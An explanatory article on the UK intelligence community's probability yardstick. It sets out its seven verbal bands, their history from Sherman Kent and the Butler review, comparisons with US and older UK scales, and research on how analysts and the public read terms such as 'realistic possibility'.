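# The UK PHIA probability yardstick: what "likely" and "realistic possibility" mean in numbers

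## What does the UK probability yardstick say, and how is it used?

The probability yardstick is a scale that UK intelligence analysts use to match seven terms, from "remote chance" to "almost certain", to numerical ranges of probability. For instance, the UK government's *National security assessment on global ecosystems* (2026) says there is a "realistic possibility" that some ecosystems, such as the coral reefs of South East Asia, start to collapse from 2030. On the yardstick, that phrase means a probability of about 40% to just under 50%, or slightly less probable than not, whereas in everyday English it can mean almost any chance worth mentioning.

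The yardstick belongs to the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA; older texts say "Analysis" instead of "Assessment"). PHIA is a post with a team inside the Joint Intelligence Organisation (JIO), which writes assessments for the prime minister and the National Security Council. According to the JIO, PHIA dates from 2005 and heads a profession of over 1,700 analysts. Senior officials from across government review and endorse assessments, usually written by the JIO, in the Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC), so that ministers receive one agreed text. Defence Intelligence, the Ministry of Defence's own intelligence organisation, developed the first common yardstick in the early 2000s (Defence Intelligence, 2023) and uses the present one in its public updates on the war in Ukraine.

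Under PHIA's *Professional Development Framework for all-source intelligence assessment* (2023), every member of the profession who does all-source assessment (drawing on all available information, secret or not) uses the yardstick. The National Cyber Security Centre applies it to every judgement and prediction it makes, according to its *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*. Police analysts use it too. The College of Policing's *Delivering effective analysis* says that without such a scale, readers may misinterpret a word that different analysts use differently, and people who quote an assessment may misrepresent it, by accident or on purpose. Officials also use the yardstick to give numerical scores to the likelihood of terrorist and cyber attacks for the National Risk Register, the government's public list of serious risks, as the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*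 explains.

All of these users give probabilities to single events. The reefs will either start to collapse or not, and nobody has a long run of identical reefs in which to count collapses. A figure such as 45% therefore expresses how strongly the assessors believe the statement on the evidence they have. Dhami (2018), in *Towards an Evidence-Based Approach to Communicating Uncertainty in Intelligence Analysis*, calls this a subjective probability. One outcome proves little about such a judgement, but if an analyst gives 45% to each of a hundred separate statements and judges well, about 45 of them turn out true. Probabilities can describe the present and the past in the same way. Whether a factory is making a weapon today is already a fact, and the probability describes the analyst's doubt about it.

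### The seven bands

The current scale is in *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment*, which the UK government published on 24 March 2025. The last column of the table adds the midpoint of each band, which Dhami, Witt and De Werd (2025) used in *Visualizing versus verbalizing uncertainty in intelligence analysis* as the single value that each term should convey.

| Term | Range of probability | Midpoint |
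|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | above 0 to about 5% | 2.5% |
| Highly unlikely | about 10 to 20% | 15% |
| Unlikely | about 25 to 35% | 30% |
| Realistic possibility | about 40 to under 50% | 45% |
| Likely or probable | about 55 to 75% | 65% |
| Highly likely | about 80 to 90% | 85% |
| Almost certain | about 95 to under 100% | 97.5% |

Only the limits at 0, 50 and 100% are exact; the others have an "approximately equal" sign. The limits at 0 and 100% exclude impossibility and certainty. The bands range in width from about five points at the ends to 20 points for "likely", so an analyst can be more precise about a very small chance than about a fairly good one.

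Some documents print different ranges, such as 40 to 50% for "realistic possibility", 0 to 5% for "remote chance" and 95 to 100% for "almost certain". For the last two terms, the College of Policing gives "at most" about 5% and "at least" about 95%, which, read strictly, includes 0 and 100%. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, gave the range for "highly unlikely" in the National Risk Register as 5 to 25%, much wider than the band in the 2025 guidance. Most of these differences are small, but the table printed with an assessment is the best guide to what its terms mean.

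### From an estimate to a sentence

In an invented example, an analyst has to judge whether a foreign parliament will ratify a defence treaty by 31 December. After reading the reporting and weighing rival explanations of the party leaders' actions, the analyst estimates a 42% probability. That falls between 40% and 50%, so the analyst writes that there is "a realistic possibility" that parliament will ratify the treaty by 31 December, and adds a confidence rating in brackets. Readers can infer the range from the term, but not the exact estimate, because 48% would have produced the same sentence.

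A late report then moves the estimate to 52%, which falls in the gap between "realistic possibility", which stops short of 50%, and "likely", which starts at about 55%. "Realistic possibility" is closer by a point, but using it would imply that ratification is less probable than not, when the analyst believes the opposite. "Likely" is on the correct side of 50%, and the "about" before 55% gives the analyst some leeway, but a reader who takes the middle of that band will assume a 65% chance. Since failure to ratify has a 48% chance, the analyst could instead write that there is a realistic possibility that parliament will not ratify. This is accurate, but it draws the reader's attention to failure.

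At exactly 50%, stating the chance of the opposite outcome doesn't help, because both outcomes have the same chance and the 2025 wording doesn't cover it. In a table that gives the range as 40 to 50%, it would count as a realistic possibility. The analyst's best option is to use none of the seven terms. PHIA's Common Analytical Standards (2025), which apply across UK intelligence assessment, let analysts use other probabilistic language if they state and explain what it means, so "an even chance (50%)" would be acceptable.

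Analysts already have words for a 50% chance. Dhami asked 26 UK intelligence analysts to describe the chance that a pointer would land on the black part of a circle. When half the circle was black, some of them wrote "even chance", "50/50" or "as likely as not", phrases they used for no other value. Dhami suggested "even chance" and "as likely as not" as terms for the middle of an official scale. When Dhami and colleagues later tested PHIA's seven terms on Dutch analysts and officer cadets, they added an eighth from the American scale, "roughly even chance", for 50%.

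### The dispute over the gaps

The yardstick has six gaps between its ranges: one around 50%, and others at 5–10%, 20–25%, 35–40%, 75–80% and 90–95%. Together they cover about 30 of the 100 percentage points.

The gaps between the ranges are deliberate. Defence Intelligence says the scale is not continuous "to avoid a false impression of accuracy". The reasoning seems to be that if "highly unlikely" ended at 22% and "unlikely" began there, readers would think analysts can tell 21% from 23%. On most intelligence questions, analysts have no data to support such a distinction.

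Dhami objected that such gaps may force analysts to distort their estimates. Dhami was criticising an earlier Defence Intelligence scale with six bands, which had no term for 11 to 14%, so an analyst who believed that something had a 12% chance had to report some other chance. The present scale has a term for 12%, but it has gaps elsewhere, and it has one more gap in total than the earlier scale.

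The gaps between bands matter more when analysts make finer estimates. An analyst who thinks in steps of five points will hardly notice them, since every multiple of five from 5 to 95% except 50% belongs to a band. For finer estimates, the nearest band is never more than about two and a half points away. That is small compared with the precision lost in any scale of this kind, given that 56% and 74% are both "likely". So the objection seems correct but minor over most of the range. It is serious around 50%, where a shift of two or three points can turn "more probable than not" into its opposite.

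The official reason for the gaps is not especially strong either. A continuous scale would have six internal boundaries, and the gaps replace each one with two edges, making twelve. Readers learn that the edges are approximate mainly from the "approximately equal" signs, which a continuous scale could also use.

### Probability and confidence

The rating in brackets answers a different question from the yardstick term. Probability concerns how likely the statement is to be true. Analytical confidence, as the UK government defines it, concerns how sound and stable the foundations of that estimate are. Analysts choose among three ratings (high, moderate and low) with the help of a PHIA evaluation tool, which has them examine three categories:

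- Information base: the information and sources behind the assessment.
- Analytical rigour: how the analysts examined that information.
- Complexity and volatility: how the subject itself affects the assessment, for example how fast the situation is changing.

Analysts include a short statement with the rating, explaining where the remaining uncertainty comes from, what effect it has and, where appropriate, what would increase their confidence.

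Suppose the treaty analyst now judges ratification "unlikely" with high confidence. Several independent sources have reported how most members intend to vote, colleagues have tried hard to argue the opposite case, and the parties' positions have not changed for months. Or the analyst might write "unlikely" with low confidence, based on one second-hand report and a single afternoon's work, while the governing coalition is changing every week. "Unlikely" means 25 to 35% in both cases, but one more report could change the low-confidence judgement to "likely" or "remote chance", while it would barely shift the high-confidence one. A minister who has time to wait therefore has much more reason to do so when confidence is low.

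An estimate made with "low confidence" could move in either direction, so the label does not mean that the true probability is lower than the yardstick term suggests.

The ecosystem assessment uses all three confidence ratings. The assessors had high confidence that ecosystems are degrading, because a large body of science supports it, but only moderate confidence about the human costs. They had low confidence about the timing of collapse because of the number of causes, complex feedback loops and a lack of data in some areas, particularly the Congo. Missing data is a weakness in the information base, and feedback loops come under complexity and volatility. The ratings are not quite consistent. In the key judgements, the UK government gives low confidence to the "realistic possibility" that the South East Asian reefs start to collapse from 2030, but in the later list of regions it gives the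 same judgement "medium" confidence, which is not one of the three official ratings.

### "Might", "could" and the Common Analytical Standards

A fixed set of terms also constrains analysts. The UK government wants them to avoid words that imply a judgement without making clear what it is, and gives the example "if X were to occur then Y might happen". "Might" and "could" are compatible with both a 2% and a 90% chance, so readers can interpret them however they like, and nobody can show afterwards that the analyst was wrong.

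The "if" in that example also matters, even when a yardstick term replaces "might". One judgement in the ecosystem assessment is that the UK is unlikely to be able to maintain food security if ecosystem collapse drives geopolitical competition for food and the country has not made its food system much more resilient. "Unlikely" means a 25 to 35% chance of coping, and so a 65 to 75% chance of failing to cope, but only if both conditions hold. To get the chance that all of this happens, a reader has to multiply by the chance that both conditions hold, which is not given in the judgement. If that chance were 45% and the chance of failing to cope were 70%, the overall chance would be 0.45 × 0.70, or about 32%. A reader who missed the "if" would put the risk at 70%, more than twice as high.

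The Common Analytical Standards set the wider rules for such sentences. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) describes them as formalising the lessons of two official inquiries into the Iraq war. Under the eight standards PHIA lists, assessments should be independent, clear, comprehensive, auditable, relevant, rigorous, objective and timely. Individual organisations can add their own detail.

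Several of the eight standards relate directly to the yardstick. To meet the standard of clarity, analysts use yardstick terms, apply a robust method for rating confidence, and say how their key judgements differ from those in earlier assessments. They should also tell customers about significant unresolved disagreements between departments. For rigour, they compare competing hypotheses, especially when a judgement is very uncertain or when an improbable event would do great damage. To keep the work auditable, they retain a fully referenced version that includes the evidence against each judgement.

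PHIA's most demanding requirement, which comes under objectivity, is that judgements be falsifiable and contain a hypothesis, a verbal probability and a timeframe. Strictly speaking, one outcome cannot falsify "likely", since likely things sometimes fail to happen, but when a judgement has all three parts, someone can later check what happened and build up a record. The ecosystem assessors met this requirement when they wrote that, without major intervention, degradation is highly likely to continue to 2050 and beyond. They came less close with the reefs, because "from 2030" gives the earliest date for the collapse to start but not the latest. Their statement that every critical ecosystem is on a pathway to collapse has a high confidence rating but neither a yardstick term nor a date, so it would be hard to score.

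## Where did the scale come from, and how does it differ from Sherman Kent's?

The idea of tying words such as "likely" to numbers came out of a misunderstanding in Washington. In March 1951 the US intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint assessment for senior officials, which concluded that a Soviet bloc invasion of Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent was then a member of the Board of National Estimates, which oversaw the text, and he later described the misunderstanding in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964).

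A few days after the estimate appeared, the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Kent what odds the board had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This jolted the chairman, whose staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then put the same question to the other board members. Although they had approved the same sentence, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

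Kent was more troubled that the board's members disagreed than that outsiders had misread the estimate. It was the office's twenty-ninth, and he wondered whether the members had only seemed to agree for five months.

### Kent's rule and Kent's table

Kent worked on a remedy with Max Foster, a lawyer who also sat on the board. They began with the word "possible". In Kent's example of a race with ten horses, it is possible that any of them will win, even the one with three legs. "Possible" therefore covers everything between impossibility and certainty. Kent and Foster wanted to keep it for important matters on which analysts could not estimate the odds, so that readers would know to make contingency plans. Their "first cardinal rule" was that nobody should modify the word, which ruled out "serious possibility", "distinct possibility" and "just possible".

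The two men drew up a table for matters on which analysts could estimate the odds. They first chose eleven phrases and attached a number to each, but gave this up because the evidence rarely justified such fine distinctions and readers would not have noticed them. They then started from the numbers instead and used only five levels.

| Kent's term | Probability | Resulting range |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93%, give or take about 6 | 87–99% |
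| Probable | 75%, give or take about 12 | 63–87% |
| Chances about even | 50%, give or take about 10 | 40–60% |
| Probably not | 30%, give or take about 10 | 20–40% |
| Almost certainly not | 7%, give or take about 5 | 2–12% |

Kent's arithmetic is rough. His ranges leave unexplained gaps at 12–20% and 60–63%. His table centres "probably not" on 30%, but he told readers that "unlikely", which he listed as a synonym, meant about one chance in four.

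### Why Kent gave up on adoption

Some colleagues liked the table enough to pin it to their office walls, and a few wanted it inside the back cover of every estimate. Others ignored it or laughed at it. The most serious resistance came from colleagues Kent called the "poets", as opposed to "mathematicians" like himself. He described them as believing that a writer on speculative matters could convey only a general sense. One accused him of trying to give language "a bogus precision".

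The poets wanted to keep phrases such as "may well" for cases in which the evidence would not support "probably" but "may" alone seemed to lose something. Kent answered that the "something" was a suggestion of odds for which the writer took no responsibility. He did concede one argument, that many readers are poets too and will miss a precise meaning however carefully the writer builds it in. "I realize the truth in the above; I am not reconciled; I deplore it," he wrote.

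Kent's scale also faced practical obstacles. Foster, his only solid ally, left early. Sticking to five phrases would have made the prose unbearable, so analysts kept adding synonyms, and a table listing them all would no longer have fitted inside the cover. Nobody could enforce the rules on senior officials either, and Kent asked who was going to tell the director of central intelligence that a phrase he had just written was not permissible. Even people who liked fixed definitions disagreed about them. Photo-interpreters used "possible" for roughly what Kent called "probable", and "probable" for what he called "almost certain".

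Kent gave up on an agreed vocabulary and settled for persuading individuals. The UK yardstick has the advantage that a central office requires analysts to use it, which was never true of his table.

### From the Butler review to seven bands

The Iraq war led to the creation of that office. The Committee of Privy Counsellors' *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004), usually called the Butler review after its chairman, Lord Butler, examined the intelligence behind the UK's case against Iraq. The committee concluded that before the war Iraq had no significant stocks, if any, of chemical or biological weapons fit for use.

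Part of the committee's criticism was about language. The JIC gave ministers a single best judgement, and its conventions did not include stating how confident it was or reporting minority views. The need for consensus led to fine shades of wording, such as "the intelligence indicates" instead of "the intelligence shows", which a busy reader could easily miss. Some JIC papers set out the limits of the intelligence in the main text but omitted them from the key judgements. More warnings were left out when officials turned JIC assessments into the public dossier of September 2002.

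The committee recommended that the intelligence community review its conventions, but it did not ask for a probability scale. It noted that American estimates sometimes included confidence levels and dissents, and it thought it undesirable for any convention to be binding. It also recommended that officials consider making analysis a specialism with its own career structure.

The UK Government's *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (March 2005), its reply to the Butler review under the same main title, announced the post of PHIA, whose holder would advise on recruitment, careers, training and analytical methods. The government did less about language. The head of the JIC's drafting staff reissued the guidance on wording, and JIC papers gained a box describing the extent and depth of the information behind them. The Butler review therefore led fairly directly to PHIA but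 is less closely connected with the yardstick.

The yardstick's origin is hard to date. Defence Intelligence places its first scale in the early 2000s, while Dhami places it in the mid-2000s, alongside the first American one. Neither gives a year. Dhami attributes the renewed interest in such scales partly to the Iraq war, so the year matters because a scale introduced before the war could not have been a response to it.

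The record is better from 2012, when Defence Intelligence issued a guidance note, *Communicating Uncertainty*. Dhami took the six-band scale from it, and also cites a 2013 JIO note on probabilistic language. The scale had PHIA's name by January 2019, when the first edition of PHIA's professional framework included a "PHIA Probability Yardstick" (PHIA, 2019). In February 2023 Defence Intelligence described an "updated form" with seven ranges.

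Neither Defence Intelligence nor PHIA explained in 2023 when or why the scale went from six bands to seven. Dhami's 2018 article still treats the six-band scale as current, which suggests the change came fairly late, though articles can lag behind practice. PHIA says that academic research informed the terms and ranges but does not name the research. One likely motive was to narrow "realistic possibility", which covered a quarter of the old scale and now covers less than half that.

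| Term | Older Defence Intelligence scale | Current yardstick |
|---|---|---|
| Remote chance (formerly "remote") | under 10% | above 0 to about 5% |
| Highly unlikely | under 10% | about 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 15–20% | about 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | 25–50% | about 40 to under 50% |
| Likely or probable | 55–70% | about 55–75% |
| Highly likely | 75–85% | about 80–90% |
| Almost certain | over 90% | about 95 to under 100% |

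The older scale treated "remote" and "highly unlikely" as interchangeable. The current scale separates them, which added a seventh band, and drops the synonyms "improbable" for "unlikely" and "very probable" for "highly likely".

### Reading old assessments

Every term except "remote chance" now stands for a higher probability than it used to. A 30% chance was a "realistic possibility" and is now "unlikely". A 20% chance has gone from "unlikely" to "highly unlikely", and a 75% chance from "highly likely" to "likely".

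Anyone who reads an old assessment with today's table will therefore tend to overestimate its probabilities. The middle of the "unlikely" band was 17.5% and is now 30%.

Readers who compare papers written on the older and current scales can misjudge whether a risk has changed. Suppose analysts using the older scale gave a foreign government a 30% chance of falling within a year, and analysts today give the same figure. The wording changes from "realistic possibility" to "unlikely", so a reader will think the danger has receded. If "unlikely" appears in both papers, the reader will see no change, although the risk has risen from 15–20% to 25–35%. PHIA requires analysts to explain how their key judgements differ from earlier ones, but this helps only if they compare the numbers behind the words.

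Analysts' track records also have to be checked against the scale in use at the time. If 18 out of 100 events that analysts had called "unlikely" on the older scale went on to happen, the analysts judged well, but against the current band they would seem to have exaggerated the risks.

### Kent, Washington and London

The American scale in the next table comes from Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets the analytic standards for US intelligence agencies. The table uses the 2015 version, which Dhami reproduces. Each row groups the terms closest to one another.

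| Kent (1964) | US directive (2015) | UK yardstick (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certainly not: 2–12% | Almost no chance, remote: 1–5% | Remote chance: above 0 to about 5% |
| no separate term | Very unlikely, highly improbable: 5–20% | Highly unlikely: about 10–20% |
| Probably not: 20–40% | Unlikely, improbable: 20–45% | Unlikely: about 25–35% |
| no separate term | no separate term | Realistic possibility: about 40 to under 50% |
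| Chances about even: 40–60% | Roughly even chance, roughly even odds: 45–55% | no term |
| Probable: 63–87% | Likely, probable: 55–80% | Likely or probable: about 55–75% |
| no separate term | Very likely, highly probable: 80–95% | Highly likely: about 80–90% |
| Almost certain: 87–99% | Almost certain, nearly certain: 95–99% | Almost certain: about 95 to under 100% |

The scales differ most around the middle. The analyst's 42% chance that the treaty would be ratified is a "realistic possibility" on the UK yardstick, "unlikely" under the American directive, and "about even" on Kent's table. A British official and an American one could therefore agree on the odds but report them to their governments in words that seem to conflict. Dhami warns of this risk and argues for research towards a common scale for countries that routinely share intelligence.

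Kent's scale and the American one both have a term that covers the later treaty estimate of 52%, but the yardstick does not. The older Defence Intelligence scale at least included 50%, at the top of "realistic possibility".

The American bands meet at their edges, so an analyst who thinks something has exactly an 80% chance could use either "likely" or "very likely". Because both terms are roughly right, this seems a smaller problem than a gap between bands, which leaves the analyst with no term at all.

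Kent listed "highly likely" as a synonym of "almost certain", which he centred on 93%, whereas the middle of the UK band for "highly likely" is 85%. The chance that the event will not happen is therefore 7% for Kent and 15% on the yardstick. An official deciding how much to spend on a fallback plan would be planning for about twice the risk if they used the yardstick.

Kent and PHIA also disagree about what analysts should do when they have almost no evidence. Kent let them write "possible", or words such as "could", "may" and "might", to admit that they could not give odds. A British analyst with thin evidence instead chooses a yardstick term and adds a low confidence rating, so others can check the judgement later. Kent's method lets analysts be more candid when they have no real basis for preferring 20% to 60%, but he admitted that customers disliked hearing that an estimate was impossible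 and tended to ask what the analysts were paid for.

### "Realistic possibility"

Kent's first rule would exclude "realistic possibility" from the scale. It has the same form as "serious possibility", the phrase that caused the trouble in 1951. Kent observed that in ordinary speech "possible" often suggests a low chance, below 40, 30 or 20%. He complained that people then add a strengthening adjective and use the word for much higher odds, leaving the reader to guess how much higher.

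Alan Barnes, who worked in Canadian intelligence, reached a similar conclusion. According to Dhami, he "banned" the phrase "realistic possibility" in a Canadian military intelligence unit because it is a compound probability. The problem seems to be that "realistic" and "possibility" each indicate something about the odds, and a reader has to work out their combined meaning. Analysts do not seem to choose the phrase either, since none of the 26 in Dhami's study used it unprompted.

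Defenders of the yardstick can fairly reply that the board members of 1951 had never agreed on what "serious possibility" meant, whereas PHIA has fixed a range for "realistic possibility" that analysts can print beside their judgements. This answers most of Kent's objection for readers who have the table, but others have only the everyday meaning of the words.

In a footnote, Kent himself gave a good reason to want a phrase like "realistic possibility". If something important has a 30% chance of being true, an analyst who follows his table has to call it "improbable" or "unlikely", which sounds far more dismissive than the analyst intends. Kent thought writers could get round this with a few more words. On the older Defence Intelligence scale, "realistic possibility" started at 25%, so analysts could use it at 30% to draw attention to the chance that the thing would happen. On the current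 scale, a 30% chance is "unlikely" again. The narrower band makes the phrase more precise, but analysts can no longer use it in the case where it was probably most useful.

### The scale in public

For most of this history the readers were officials, who could ask an analyst what a phrase meant, as the Policy Planning chairman did. The September 2002 dossier was the JIC's first public document, and the Committee of Privy Counsellors concluded from it that governments must explain the limits of intelligence when they use it in public debate.

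The war in Ukraine brought the yardstick to a much larger audience. Defence Intelligence tweeted President Putin's invasion plan the week before Russian forces entered the country, then published regular assessments on Twitter using the yardstick's terms. In *The Defence Intelligence Daily 'Intelligence Update'*, Philip Davies describes considerable press attention, including an almost daily item in the *Evening Standard*, a London newspaper.

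A newspaper can quote "realistic possibility" without the table, and its readers cannot easily ask the analyst what the term means. In February 2023, a year into the war, Defence Intelligence published a short public explanation of the terms, with the scale as an infographic.

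## Do readers take the words to mean what the scale says?

On average, readers take "unlikely", "likely" and "highly likely" to mean roughly what the UK scale says, but they tend to take "remote chance" and "realistic possibility" to mean higher probabilities than the scale gives. The evidence comes from analysts, officer cadets and members of the public, not from the ministers analysts write for.

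### How analysts use and read the terms

Analysts themselves do not agree on the words. In Dhami's study, 26 UK analysts described spinners showing eleven levels of chance. They used 145 distinct phrases, with each analyst using about ten on average. "Unlikely" was the most popular term from the official scale, used by 58% of them, followed by "likely" at 50%, while only one analyst used "remote".

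They also used the same word for very different chances. They used "unlikely" for anything from 10% to 40%, which on the current yardstick runs from "highly unlikely" to "realistic possibility", and "possible" for anything from 10% to 60%. A spinner is easier to describe than an intelligence question because the chance is visible on the page, whereas an analyst first has to estimate it.

In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (2015), Ho, Budescu and colleagues asked 34 Canadian and 27 UK analysts how well each of eleven percentages, from 0 to 100, could replace a given phrase. The ratings form a curve for each phrase, which peaks at the percentage that fits it best. The researchers used the Canadian curves to build a new scale, placing each boundary where one phrase began to fit better than its neighbour. When they tested the scale on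 the UK analysts' readings, 79% fell inside the new bands, compared with 56% for the Defence Intelligence scale then in use. The new bands were generally wider, which probably explains part of the improvement.

That experiment did not include "realistic possibility", but Dhami and colleagues included it when they tested 62 Dutch analysts and officer cadets. Participants saw a chart that linked twelve people to an insurgent group, with a probability term on each link, and estimated the chance that each person belonged to the group.

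| Term | Middle of current UK band | UK analysts, average best fit | Dutch analysts and cadets, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | 2.5% | 17% | 30% |
| Highly unlikely | 15% | 18% | 10% |
| Unlikely | 30% | 28% | 30% |
| Realistic possibility | 45% | not tested | 60% |
| Likely | 65% | 74% | 70% |
| Highly likely | 85% | not tested | 85% |
| Almost certain | 97.5% | 89% | 95% |

The table supports the view that the yardstick's bands for "unlikely", "likely" and "highly likely" match what an average reader already understands by those words. The UK analysts' reading of "unlikely" fits the current band better than the older scale's band of 15–20%.

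The argument fails for "remote chance" and "realistic possibility". The typical Dutch participant put "realistic possibility" above 50%, although its band ends below that, and put "remote chance" above "highly unlikely", which reverses the official order. These participants were not native English speakers and did not see the numerical bands, so a British official who could see the table might do better. But a language barrier can hardly explain why UK analysts put "remote chance" at 17%, more than three times the top of its band.

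Readers also disagree more than the averages suggest. The Dutch estimates for "remote chance" ran from 5% to 65%. Participants who met the same term twice on the chart gave the same number 84% of the time, so the spread reflected settled differences in how they understood the words, not carelessness. Even if the average matches the scale, one minister may read a term as 10% and another as 50%.

Dhami and colleagues concluded that PHIA should stop using "realistic possibility". The UK analysts in the spinner study never used the phrase unprompted, and the Dutch speakers took it to mean a chance above 50%, when the yardstick puts it below 50%. The experiment on Dutch speakers would be weak evidence for the change on its own.

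### Words, numbers or both

The obvious remedy is to show readers the numbers. Mandel and Irwin (2021) tested several ways of doing this in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*. Mandel, a psychologist at Canada's defence research agency, is a leading critic of verbal scales. The experiment used NATO's scale, on which "unlikely" means 10–40% and "likely" means 60–90%.

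The 1,202 participants were adults in Canada and the United States whose first language was English. They read a senior analyst's forecast that half of a group of 1,000 displaced civilians would survive or, in another version, that half would die. One group of participants read that this outcome was "likely" or "unlikely", another read only the numerical range, and a third read the word with the range in brackets. Everyone saw the NATO scale beforehand and could look at it again before the questions began, but not while answering. Some of the words-only group saw a version of the scale that listed the terms in order without any numbers.

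Participants then gave their best estimate of the probability the analyst had in mind, along with the lowest and highest values the analyst might have meant. Mandel and Irwin measured agreement with the scale in three ways:

- Whether the best estimate fell inside the official range.
- How far the best estimate was from the middle of that range.
- How much of the participant's own range, from lowest to highest, fell inside the official one.

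On the last measure, someone who takes "likely" to mean 50–80% scores 67%, because 20 of those 30 points lie between 60% and 90%.

Numbers alone and the combined format both did better than words on all three measures, and neither did better than the other. Participants who had read only the word scored 40% on the range measure, even after seeing the full table. The published averages imply a score a little above 70% for the other two formats. In the words-only group, the median readings of "likely" and "unlikely" were both about 50%, so the typical reader learned almost nothing from the word.

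Many of these participants answered 50%, which can mean either "even odds" or "no idea". They were at least six times as likely to do so as people who read a numerical range. About 11% of the words-only group answered 50% and gave no range around it, compared with 0.3% in each of the other groups. Mandel and Irwin suspect that such people cannot turn a probability word into a number. When they excluded everyone who answered about 50%, the median readings of both words moved into NATO's ranges, and the advantage of numbers shrank but did not disappear.

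The table helped little. Participants who had seen it with numbers scored 40% on the range measure, compared with 33% for those who had seen only the ordered terms. Seeing the numbers in the table did not make participants' best estimates more accurate on either of the other measures. In the words-only group, people who chose to look at the scale again did better than those who did not, but still worse than people who had numbers in the sentence. These results are evidence against relying on a table at the front or back of an assessment, where UK readers usually see the yardstick.

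Some participants may have answered 50% because the forecast referred to "half" of the civilians. That cannot be the whole explanation, because participants in another online experiment, about a share price, took "unlikely" to mean 48% on average. Both experiments recruited from the same commercial survey panel, whose members may have read less closely than officials would.

More motivated readers did better in a 2019 study, *Verbal probabilities*, by Wintle, Fraser and colleagues. The 924 participants had signed up to hear about a research project, and just over half were Australian. They read eight sentences from US intelligence reports, with terms from the American scale, and on average took "unlikely" to mean 29% and "likely" to mean 73%. How the official ranges were presented still made a large difference.

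| How readers could see the range | Overlap with official range | Best estimates inside it |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 32% | 59% |
| By opening a table | 39% | 64% |
| By moving the mouse over the term | 40% | 65% |
| In brackets after the term | 66% | 82% |

Fewer than half of the people who could open the table did, and those who did opened it for about two of the eight sentences. Even when the range appeared in brackets beside the word, 18% of best estimates fell outside it.

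The overlap scores in this experiment are somewhat harsh. A reader who took "even chance" to mean 45–55%, when the scale defines it as 40–60%, would score only 50%, even though the reader's range falls entirely within the scale's. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, recalculated the results with their own measure, which would score that reader at 100%. Agreement rose in every format and was still highest with the brackets.

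UK analysts could easily add the range in brackets, as in "likely (about 55–75%)". Mandel and Irwin object that readers may mistake the range that defines the word for the analyst's margin of error on the event. The treaty analyst who estimates 42% and writes "realistic possibility (40–50%)" might seem to have ruled out 38%. Mandel and Irwin would rather the analyst drop the word and give a number, or a range chosen for that event. Their experiment gives some support for this, because the words made no measurable difference once the numbers were there. But it tested only how people read one sentence, not what they remembered or did afterwards.

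### Hidden advice

Mandel's other objections would hold even if every reader had memorized the bands. One is that probability words can imply advice as well as a probability. "Unlikely" draws attention to the event not happening, which implies that the reader need not prepare for it.

In two experiments, 859 people in Canada and the United States imagined acting on a financial adviser's forecast about a share. Some read that a large rise was "unlikely", and others that it had "about a 20% chance" (25% in the second experiment). Participants rated the adviser who had used the word as less credible than the one who had given the number if the price then rose, and as more credible if it fell. They seem to have taken "unlikely" as a recommendation not to buy, and judged the adviser by how it turned out. For "likely" and its numerical equivalent, the format made no difference.

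This is awkward for intelligence analysts, who are supposed to inform a minister's decision without steering it. Numbers are not neutral either. "A 30% chance of a coup" makes the reader think about the coup, and "a coup is unlikely" about its absence. Karl Teigen, a psychologist who has studied such expressions since the 1980s, argues that both words and numbers carry meanings beyond the probability, and that it is too narrow to treat words as poor substitutes for numbers. The share experiments suggest only that readers take a weaker hint from low numbers than from "unlikely".

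Vague words also give writers room to persuade. *Numbers Tell, Words Sell* (Thaler, Toma and Wang, 2024) found that people use words strategically when they want to influence a reader's estimate. The yardstick limits this, because an analyst who follows it cannot call a 45% chance "likely". But "likely" still covers a range of 20 percentage points, so an analyst who wants a 56% chance to sound strong can call it "likely" and still follow the yardstick.

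### Very small chances

"Remote chance" covers both one chance in 20 and one in a million. The difference matters when the event would be a disaster, though it may not for most purposes. Suppose an attack would cost £10 billion. At a 5% chance the expected loss is £500 million, and at 0.1% it is £10 million. An official deciding how much to spend on prevention needs to know which figure is closer.

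Readers then add their own error. The UK analysts took "remote chance" to mean 17% on average, and a reader who does the same will expect a loss of £1.7 billion. Dhami and colleagues concluded that none of the British, American and NATO scales can convey very low probabilities.

Adding a term below "remote chance" would probably not help. Ho and colleagues found that their Canadian analysts' curves for "remote chance" and "very unlikely" were practically identical, so readers would be unlikely to distinguish a further term. Analysts could instead write "about one in 1,000", which PHIA's standards seem to allow, but they often have no good basis for choosing between one in 1,000 and one in 100. When they do have one, such as a long record of similar events, writing "remote chance" leaves that information out.

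### Combining judgements

Readers often need to combine two judgements. Suppose the defence treaty takes effect only if two parliaments ratify it, analysts call each ratification "likely", and neither vote affects the other. The chance that both ratify is the product of the two probabilities, which ranges from about 30% (0.55 × 0.55) at the bottom of the "likely" band to about 56% (0.75 × 0.75) at the top.

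On the UK scale, that range runs from "unlikely" through "realistic possibility" to the lower end of "likely", including the gaps between those terms. A reader who takes the middle of each band gets 42%, a "realistic possibility". A reader who works from the words alone may well assume that two likely things are likely to happen together, which is wrong over most of the range. With three such votes, the chance that all succeed is between 17% and 42%.

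If the assessments had given 70% for each parliament, a reader could have multiplied the two figures to get 49%. In *Arithmetic computation with probability words and numbers*, Mandel, Dhami and colleagues (2021) tested how well people average and multiply probabilities given as words or as numbers. They expected people to do worse with words, partly because nobody learns to do arithmetic with them. Dhami and colleagues, summarising that work, say that analysts guess when they combine verbal probabilities and are less accurate as a result.

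An analyst who made both estimates can multiply the original figures before choosing a word. People who receive only the words, such as analysts in another agency or a minister's private office, have no figures to multiply. If they were given numbers they could do the calculation, though they could not tell from the numbers alone whether the two votes are independent.

### Why analysts still prefer words

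Dhami reports Alan Barnes's finding that Canadian analysts resisted using numbers. They thought it hard to calculate a figure for a one-off event, feared that a number would make their judgments look more precise than they were, and worried that managers would use the numbers to grade them.

The first reason applies to the yardstick too, because an analyst needs some idea of the number to choose between "unlikely" and "realistic possibility". As for being graded, PHIA already wants judgements that others can check.

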